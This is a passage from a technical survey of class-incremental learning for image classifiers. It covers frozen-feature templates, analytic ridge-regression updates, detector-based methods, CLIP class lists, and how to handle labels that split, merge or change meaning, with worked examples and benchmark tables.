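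Templates take up little space, about 154,000 numbers for 200 classes with 768 features each. Their accuracy depends on the dataset. *RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested nearest-mean classification on the features of a pretrained vision transformer. It reached 83.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.9% for an output layer trained jointly on all the classes. On a collection of car photographs, the figures were 37.7% and 51.7%.

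One reason is that a mean contains no information about how a class varies. A richer template is a probability distribution, such as a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance matrix for each class. The classifier picks the class whose distribution makes the image's features most probable, and adding a class means fitting one more distribution. However, a covariance matrix for 768 features has about 590,000 entries, so 200 classes would need 118 million, more than the transformer's 84 million weights. Classifiers usually save space by using one matrix for all classes. SLDA, which does this, averaged 68.0% in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, slightly more than DER++, without storing any images.

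### Running sums over frozen features

With frozen features, engineers can also train an output layer on one class after another and end up with exactly the weights that joint training would have produced. This requires a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. Let $h_n$ be the feature vector of example $n$, and let $y_n$ be its target, with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. *Ridge regression* chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

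$$\sum_n \lVert W^{\top}h_n - y_n\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. This problem has an exact solution:

$$W = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}C, \qquad G=\sum_n h_n h_n^{\top}, \qquad C=\sum_n h_n y_n^{\top}.$$

The solution depends on the examples only through $G$ and $C$, which are sums with one term per example. Engineers can add an example's terms to these sums and then delete the example. The order of arrival doesn't matter, so after the last class the sums and the weights are the same as if all the data had arrived together. *ACIL* (2022) brought this approach to class-incremental learning, where it is called analytic learning.

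A new class adds a column to $C$. Old examples contribute nothing to that column, because their target for the new class is zero, but they still influence the new class through $G$. If the new class has the weight vector $w$, the sum of its squared scores on all the old examples is

$$\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{old}} (w^{\top}h_n)^2 = w^{\top}G_{\text{old}}\,w .$$

The engineers can therefore use the matrix to keep the "robot" score low on old pedestrians, even after deleting every pedestrian image. This doesn't contradict the 2019 argument against regularisation, because that argument doesn't apply to learners that keep a model of the old data.

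A small example shows the calculation. Set $\lambda=1$, and let the old data consist of one car with features (1, 0) and one pedestrian with features (0, 1). The weights are then (0.5, 0) for "car" and (0, 0.5) for "pedestrian". A robot arrives with features (1, 1). Adding its terms gives

$$G+\lambda I=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\frac18\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&2\\-1&3&2\end{pmatrix},$$

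with one column each for car, pedestrian and robot. The robot scores 0.25 for "car", 0.25 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "robot". The old car scores 0.375, −0.125 and 0.25, so it keeps its label, and so does the pedestrian. Unlike the means in a nearest-mean classifier, the old weights have changed. Those for "car" went from (0.5, 0) to (0.375, −0.125), which lowers the robot's score for "car" from 0.5 to 0.25.

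Engineers don't have to invert the matrix from scratch each time. *DS-AL* (2024) gives the update for a new batch with features $X$ and targets $Y$, where $R$ stands for the inverse $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$:

$$R_k = R_{k-1}-R_{k-1}X^{\top}(I+XR_{k-1}X^{\top})^{-1}XR_{k-1}, \qquad W_k = W_{k-1}+R_kX^{\top}(Y-XW_{k-1}).$$

Before the update, $W_{k-1}$ gets a column of zeros for each new class. The update then changes the weights based on the errors the old weights make on the new batch.

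The equality with joint training covers only the output layer. To get better features, RanPAC first trains small add-on modules on the classes of the first stage and then freezes them. It also passes the 768 features through a fixed random layer with 10,000 nonlinear outputs, which makes the classes easier to separate. McDonnell and colleagues measured what each step adds:

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | Car photographs |
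|---|---|---|
| Nearest mean | 83.4% | 37.7% |
| Running sums | 87.0% | 62.2% |
| Running sums, random layer | 89.0% | 66.0% |
| Running sums, random layer, first-stage training | 92.2% | 77.5% |
| Joint training of the output layer | 87.9% | 51.7% |
| Joint training of the whole network | 93.8% | 86.9% |

RanPAC beat joint training of an ordinary output layer on both datasets. Joint training of the whole network beat RanPAC by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by more than nine on the cars, where small details distinguish the classes.

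Class order affects RanPAC only through the first-stage training, which probably explains why its accuracy barely changed across the 90 class orders that Lai and colleagues tested. The same sums also work with a fixed label set, where images from a new domain add to the existing columns of $C$. RanPAC reached 96.7% accuracy on the 50 household objects of CORe50.

The method fails if the features don't separate the new class from the old ones. Suppose the extractor responds to wheels and handlebars but not to pedals, and gives scooters and bicycles the same feature vectors. No output layer can then tell them apart. The running sums give exactly the same result as joint training, so they fail here too. A random layer doesn't help either, since identical inputs give identical outputs.

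Retraining the extractor could bring the missing detail back, but $G$ and $C$ contain features from the old extractor, and recomputing them would require the deleted images. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) describes this as a dilemma, because freezing the extractor limits what the system can learn and updating it destroys the accumulated history. Another drawback, according to *SPARCL* (2026), is that all classes share one inverse matrix, so every new class affects the weights of all the old ones. With 10,000 random features, RanPAC's matrix also has 100 million entries, and engineers have to keep it as long as they expect more classes.

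Many recent methods allow the features to adapt a little by training a small add-on module, or *adapter*, at each stage. With one adapter per stage, the system has to store them all and may pick the wrong one for an image. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Adapter Fusion*, merge them instead. After stage $t$, each weight in the single remaining adapter is

$$\theta^{*}_t=\beta\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\beta\,\theta^{*}_{t-1}+(1-2\beta)\,\theta_t,$$

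a weighted average of the new adapter's starting value, the previous merged adapter and the newly trained one. The method calculates $\beta$ separately for each weight. It improved accuracy by up to 2.75% over earlier methods, but the result is a compromise between stages, without the exact equality that frozen features allow.

### Separate models and a detector for each

Another approach gives each group of classes its own model and uses out-of-distribution detection to decide which model's answer to use. Kim and colleagues proved that class-incremental learning depends on such detection, and combined HAT with existing detectors. Lin and colleagues argue that those detectors solve a harder problem than necessary. They are designed to recognise anything outside their classes, which can't be listed in advance. In class-incremental learning, a detector only has to recognise the classes of the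 other groups, and the system can store examples of those.

The examples matter because an input can look typical of one group and still belong to another. Suppose a feature averages zero in both group A and group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in A and 0.1 in B. Zero is the most typical value for A, but it is ten times as probable under B. A value of 1 is less typical of A but almost certainly comes from it, because it is ten standard deviations from B's average. A detector trained only on A would wrongly rank the input at zero as more likely to belong to A than the input at 1.

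Lin and colleagues' method, TPL, therefore estimates the ratio of the two probabilities. It works as follows:

1. For each new group, TPL trains a part of the network that later training can't change. The group's output layer has an extra "other" unit, which learns from stored images of earlier groups.
2. To label an image, every group's model scores it. The score rises if the features are close to one of the group's class means and far from the stored images of other groups. TPL combines this with the model's highest raw output.
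3. A softmax turns the groups' scores into probabilities, and TPL multiplies them by each model's probabilities for its own classes, leaving out "other".

On the five streams, TPL averaged 76.2%, compared with 73.7% for the best earlier method. Halving the memory lowered TPL's average by less than a point and DER++'s by almost five. TPL uses the stored images mainly to recognise the group, and protects old knowledge by other means.

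Gupta and colleagues tested whether the stored images are necessary. Their method, BUILD, trains each group's model only on that group's images and applies a standard detector at prediction time. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, BUILD reached 73.5%, while MORE, a similar method with 2,000 stored images, reached 70.4%. In 20 stages, BUILD was about a point behind MORE. TPL had reached 76.5% in ten stages with the same pretrained network, so stored images may still add a few points, but its class orders were different.

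These methods are sensitive to the choice of detector. BUILD's accuracy in ten stages ranged from 57.0% to 73.5% depending on the detector and scoring rule, and MORE's accuracy fell to 1.9% with one combination. Engineers have to make this choice before they know which classes will arrive. Each image also has to pass through every group's model, so prediction slows as groups are added.

### Prediction from a list of examples

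The label set can be stored outside the network. In the frozen model of Narayanan and colleagues, it consists of the classes that have examples in memory. They first trained the model on many small classification problems made from handwritten letters, so that it learned to work out classes from examples. To add a digit, they put five labelled images of it in the memory.

With digits arriving in pairs, this frozen model averaged 79.4%, and DER++ with an equally large memory averaged 74.9%. When the ten labels were fixed and the digits were rotated further at each stage, DER++ did better, averaging 91.8% to the frozen model's 78.9%, probably because DER++ could train on all the data from each stage, while the frozen model had only five examples per class.

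A frozen model can still lose accuracy on old classes. In the worst of five runs, accuracy on twos and threes fell from 80% to 56% when sixes and sevens arrived. Of the 320 images the model had classified correctly, it now misclassified 108, including 92 twos that it labeled as sevens. Its internal representation of these images had hardly changed. Most of the misclassified twos had strokes like those of a "z", as did three of the five stored sevens. These twos resembled the new class more than their own. A better choice of stored sevens might have avoided many of these errors.

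### Typing the name of a class

Some image models can add a class without any examples of it. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, has one network for images and one for text, trained together on images and captions from the web so that matching pairs get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user types a list of class names. CLIP turns each name into a phrase such as "a photo of a bicycle", computes the phrase's vector, and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. Each text vector serves as the template for its class, so a user can add a class by typing its name, such as "delivery robot".

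Adding a name to the list CLIP chooses from can't improve its accuracy on images of the old classes. If the correct name scores highest among 100 names, it also scores highest among any five of them that include it. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured how much accuracy falls. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five, such as insects or flowers. When a version of CLIP chose only among the five names in an image's own group, it was right 78.0% of the time. As they added the names of the other groups, accuracy on the same images averaged 68.9%.

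The drop in accuracy depended on the classes. Accuracy on insects fell from 81.2% to 57.0% once all 100 names were on the list. As the list grew, accuracy fell by an average of 21 points on medium-sized mammals but only half a point on flowers. Three names chosen to cause confusion were enough to cause a severe drop. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors to names whose text vectors lie too close together. *From Open-Vocabulary to Vocabulary-Free Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives the similar explanation that every added class makes the space of meanings more crowded.

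When a model uses the names while it processes the image, however, changing the list can affect its results on the classes that remain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of object detector in *The Cost of Omission*. When they shortened the list from 80 names to eight, one detector lost up to 16.2 points of average precision on those eight classes. With "bowl" on the list but not "vase", it reported a vase as a bowl. Adding the names of other objects in the picture recovered 12.4 points, even though the detector was not allowed to report them. Adding the same number of names of absent objects helped little. A name closely related to a requested class could make detection worse, for example by lowering the score of a real train.

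The paper's method, NoM, uses this result. CLIP suggests names for what is in the picture, a filter removes those closely related to the requested classes, and the detector receives the remaining names but can output only a requested class. This recovered 79% of the loss. The names a model receives can therefore differ from its allowed outputs, and only the allowed outputs are a label set in the sense of concept stationarity.

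The class names used in training also continue to affect results. *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) covers models that assign a typed name to every pixel. With the training images held constant, adding or removing a class's closest counterpart in the list of training names changed the overlap between predicted and true areas for that class by 21 points. Swapping in unrelated names had no effect. Training raises the scores of names similar to those on the training list, so the model assigns them pixels that belong to classes with less similar names.

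Standard tests can hide this dependence. In *Stepping Out of Similar Semantic Space for Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that most categories in existing tests closely resembled the training ones. Fine-tuning CLIP raised accuracy on those tests but lowered it on a new benchmark with less familiar categories. The new benchmark also has an "other" category, which earlier tests often leave out.

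With a typed list, the network no longer fixes the number of labels, so concept stationarity depends on how people use the model. A city can keep the same three names for years or change them every morning. The model still chooses each prediction from a finite list, so a delivery robot gets a wrong label until somebody types its name or adds an "other" option. If the list stays the same, earlier test results remain relevant as long as the images stay similar. The city has to test the old classes again after adding even one name, even though the weights have not changed.

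## Labels that split, merge or change meaning

Besides adding labels for new kinds of objects, such as the delivery robot in the street camera example, people revise the labels a classifier already uses. An animal shelter that has recorded every dog as "dog" may later want to record the breed. Doctors may decide that two diseases are the same disease. Many of the old labels are still partly right after such a revision, so the designer has to decide what to do with them.

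### One label becomes several

When "dog" splits into breeds, the old labels are still correct but too coarse. *IIRC* (Abdelsalam, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark for this situation. In its smaller version, a classifier first learns ten broad classes of photograph, such as "vehicles". It then learns five more classes at a time, including both broad ones and narrow ones such as "bus", until it has learned 115. Each training image has only one label, even when a broad and a narrow one both apply, but in the test the classifier has to give every label that applies.

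If $Y$ is the set of correct labels and $\hat Y$ the set of predicted ones, the score for an image is

$$\frac{|Y\cap\hat Y|}{|Y\cup\hat Y|}\times\frac{|Y\cap\hat Y|}{|\hat Y|}.$$

For a picture of a bus, "vehicles" alone scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. "Vehicles, bus, train" scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44, because the second factor penalises wrong extra labels.

After the last stage, replay with 20 stored images per class averaged 0.13. Storing every old image raised this to 0.35, less than half of the way to the 0.63 reached by also adding the new labels to those images. The networks use a separate sigmoid for each label, so a stored image of a bus labelled only "vehicles" probably trains the network not to predict "bus".

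Some networks also confused a subclass with the broader class. After ten further stages, a method called iCaRL-norm labelled 94% of pickup trucks as vehicles. But it also labelled 44% of vehicles as pickup trucks, when only 12.5% were.

### Training on labels that are too coarse

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, avoid this conflict by using the known relation between old and new labels. Their classifier can have output units for the narrow classes only, and it obtains the probability of a broad class by adding:

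$$P(\text{dog}\mid x)=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{breeds}}P(k\mid x).$$

An old image labelled "dog" can then train the breed classifier through the loss $-\ln P(\text{dog}\mid x)$. For each breed $k$, the gradient on its score is $p_k - p_k/P(\text{dog}\mid x)$. Suppose the network has three labels and gives an old picture of a dog these probabilities:

| | Cat | Poodle | Terrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
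| Gradient if the label is "dog" | 0.30 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Gradient if the label is "poodle" | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.20 |

Suppose an image is labelled only "dog", and the network gives the two breeds, "poodle" and "terrier", a combined probability of 0.70, so the loss is 0.36. A training step on this label lowers the score for "cat" and raises the scores for both breeds, whereas a step on the label "poodle" would lower the score for "terrier". The "dog" step raises the score for "poodle" more than the score for "terrier" because the network already considered "poodle" more likely. If the dog is a terrier, the step makes that mistake slightly worse. Coarse labels help the network separate dogs from cats, but it has to learn the breeds from images with breed labels.

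Lin and colleagues trained a network on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. It first learned 123 biological orders from 50,000 photographs, then 810 species from 50,000 others. Training on the second set alone gave an accuracy of 73.6%. They then added the older photographs, which were labelled only by order. For each of these, they summed the network's probabilities for all the species in the labelled order and trained it to raise that total. Accuracy rose to 83.6%.

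Freezing the features after the first stage gave only 50.8%. Training a network to recognise orders does little to teach it the details that distinguish species within an order. Methods that add classes to frozen features would therefore need features from broader training.

### A street dataset revised

Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images for research on self-driving cars, had 66 classes in its 2017 version and has 124 in its 2021 version, which uses the same images. Mapillary published no table matching the old classes to the new ones, so Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *CLEO*, reconstructed one by comparing the annotations. All the new classes came from ten old ones. Fourteen of the new classes, including "traffic island", had previously been "unlabelled".

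Narrower labels, such as signs for shops and for advertisements, replaced "billboard". The label "road" remained, but its meaning narrowed because annotators now label parking aisles and road shoulders separately. Comparing the two lists of names would not reveal this change.

### Several labels become one

A merger often needs no training at all. If a patient can have only one of the diseases on the list, and doctors merge A and B into D, then

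$$P(D\mid x)=P(A\mid x)+P(B\mid x).$$

Suppose labels A and B merge into D, and a classifier gives a patient probabilities of 0.30 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.45 for C. Before the merge, the answer was C. The software now has to add the probabilities for A and B before it chooses, which gives D 0.55 and makes it the answer. If the software only renamed A and B in the final answers, this patient would still get C. Muralidhara and colleagues recommend combining predictions in this way because it leaves the network unchanged and so causes no further forgetting.

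Addition is not enough in several situations:

- *The old labels can occur together.* If a patient can have both diseases, separate sigmoids might give 0.8 and 0.7, which add up to 1.5. The probability of having at least one is somewhere between 0.8 and 1, depending on how often the diseases coincide.
- *The new definition is wider.* If D also includes mild cases that doctors used to call healthy, A and B together don't cover it.
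- *Only part of an old class joins the merger.* The classifier then has to learn to divide the old class before it can add anything.

The last case occurred in Mapillary's revision, where Lin and colleagues found that some objects from an old class went into a merged class while others received new, narrower labels. Their summing method can't represent this because it assigns each new class a single parent. It scored 31.04% on Mapillary, compared with 31.05% for a network with separate output layers for the old and new label lists.

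### Background that later gets a name

In image segmentation, a network labels every pixel, and "background" covers whatever has no label of its own. Suppose annotators mark only people in the first batch of images and only cars in the second. A pixel on a car is correctly "background" in the first batch and "car" in the second, which Lesort and colleagues would class as real concept drift. A pixel on a person changes from "person" to "background", so ordinary training on the second batch would teach the network that people are background.

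Cermelli, Mancini and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, change the loss in two places. Let $q(k)$ be the new network's probability for label $k$ at some pixel, and let $b$ be the background. If the new annotation is "background", the pixel may belong to an old class, so the loss accepts either answer:

$$-\ln\Bigl(q(b)+\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old}}q(k)\Bigr).$$

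For a pixel on a person, the network might give 0.90 to "person", 0.05 to "car" and 0.05 to "background". The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.05$, about 3.0, which would push the network hard towards "background". The changed loss is $-\ln 0.95$, about 0.05.

The second change concerns *distillation*, LwF's way of training the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. The old network's "background" may include cars, so its probability is compared with

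$$q(b)+\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{new}}q(k).$$

Suppose the old network gives a pixel on a car 0.10 for "person" and 0.90 for "background", and the new one gives 0.10 for "person", 0.85 for "car" and 0.05 for "background". The new network's "car" and "background" probabilities add up to the old network's 0.90 for "background", so the outputs agree exactly. Standard distillation would leave out "car", rescale the other two probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33, and train the new network to reduce the resulting mismatch with the old one.

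Cermelli and colleagues also start each new output unit with a copy of the background unit's weights, adjusted so that the new classes and the background share the old background probability equally. They tested the three changes on Pascal VOC, which has 20 kinds of object. The network learned 15 of these first. The table gives the mean overlap between predicted and true areas across all classes.

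| Method | Last five classes added together | Last five added one by one |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| EWC | 27.1% | 1.3% |
| LwF | 53.3% | 1.8% |
| LwF with the changed loss for annotations | 57.0% | 9.9% |
| The same, with changed distillation | 66.3% | 27.2% |
| The same, with the new starting weights | 69.0% | 29.7% |
| Joint training | 77.4% | 77.4% |

The first sum doesn't determine whether a background pixel shows a person or an empty street, so that information has to come from the old network. *SAILS* (2026) reviews methods that use the old network to label old objects in the new images, and notes that any object the network misses is then treated as background. Another method adds an "unknown" class to separate possible future objects from the true background.

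Newer methods learn the added classes much better. *PILOT* (2026) reports a test on Cityscapes street scenes that began with 14 classes and added five more one by one. Its method reached 49.2% on the added classes, compared with 19.2% for an improved version of Cermelli and colleagues' method. Differences between the underlying networks may explain part of this gap.

Muralidhara and colleagues apply the same idea to any class that splits. If "bicycle" separates from "vehicle", they compare the old network's output for "vehicle" with the new network's combined output for "vehicle" and "bicycle". On Cityscapes, seven broad classes split into 19 over six stages, and the network had no access to old data. Their method reached 40.6%, compared with 18.9% for Cermelli and colleagues' method and 55.6% for joint training. On Mapillary, their method reached 21.4% when all the old classes split at once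 but 6.5% when they split one after another, so frequent small revisions may hurt performance more than one large revision.

### One label, changing appearance

A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes belong to the same species, so a classifier that names species should give both the same label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such changes in *When Classes Evolve*. It has 18,895 images of 200 classes in ten domains, including insects, plants and manufactured objects. Each class has an early and a late stage, and the learner always receives the early one first. The label set grows because classes arrive ten at a time, but the late stage of a class adds only new kinds of input for a known label.

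All the methods compared started from the same pretrained CLIP model. The last column shows how far each method's accuracy on the early stage of a class had fallen from its original level by the end, averaged over the classes.

| Method | Final accuracy | Loss on the early stage |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL, which uses class averages | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| DCE, designed for fixed labels | 38.9% | 22.6% |
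| MOS, designed for new classes | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| STAGE, Zhang and colleagues' method | 56.4% | 7.5% |

STAGE stores a fixed template of each class's early stage and learns 50 patterns of change that all classes share. To predict what a class will look like later, it combines the five patterns that best match the early template. It then compares a test image with both the early and predicted templates, without information about the image's stage.

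Having two templates doesn't explain most of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues gave another method, PROOF, one template per stage, its accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 41.1%. The difficulty varies greatly between domains. In a separate test on the 20 object classes, all twelve methods finished above 92%, even with three stages per class.

A designer could also give the caterpillar and butterfly of each species separate labels and add their probabilities afterwards, as with merged diseases. Zhang and colleagues object that training would then push the two stages apart, but their main comparison doesn't include this option. It would be worth testing, since the final answer depends only on the sum.

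### Forget, keep or translate

After a revision, a designer can discard the old labels, keep them alongside the new ones, or translate between the two lists. Lin and colleagues' iNaturalist experiment shows how much annotation each choice requires.

| Use of the old labels | Species labels needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace them on the old photographs, with no new photographs | 50,000 | 71.3% |
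| Discard them and label new photographs | 50,000 | 73.6% |
| Keep them, with a separate output layer for orders | 50,000 | 83.0% |
| Translate them by summing probabilities | 50,000 | 83.6% |
| Translate them and guess the species in old photographs | 50,000 | 84.3% |
| Replace them and label new photographs too | 100,000 | 84.5% |

A network trained on the new photographs predicts the species in the old ones, and each old photograph's known order rules out impossible answers. In the earlier example, ruling out "cat" raises the probabilities of "poodle" and "terrier" from 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.71 and 0.29. This method scored within 0.2 points of relabelling everything, at half the annotation cost.

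Lin and colleagues conclude that annotators should always label new images instead of relabelling old ones, but not all of their own results support this. With 9,000 Mapillary images per version, relabelling the old images gave 35.0% and labelling new ones 34.1%, although these were single runs that did not use the old labels. They also assume that a label costs the same on an old image as on a new one, and they leave out the cost of collecting new images. An annotator who already knows that a picture shows a dog might choose a breed more quickly. Most dataset makers relabel from scratch anyway, to avoid carrying over old mistakes.

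Merging classes requires no new annotation when each old class fits entirely within one new class. For example, each species belongs to one order, so software can convert species labels into order labels without examining the photographs. Converting order labels into species labels requires a person or a network trained with species labels. Splitting a class therefore requires new labels for at least some of the images.

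When a label changes its meaning, the difficulty of correcting old labels depends on what else the system has stored. After the reader of property news buys a home, "not relevant" becomes wrong for old articles on holiday homes but may still be right for articles on office buildings. If the system has stored each article's subject, a simple rule can correct the old labels. Otherwise, someone has to reread the articles, or the system has to discard those labels and wait for new ones.
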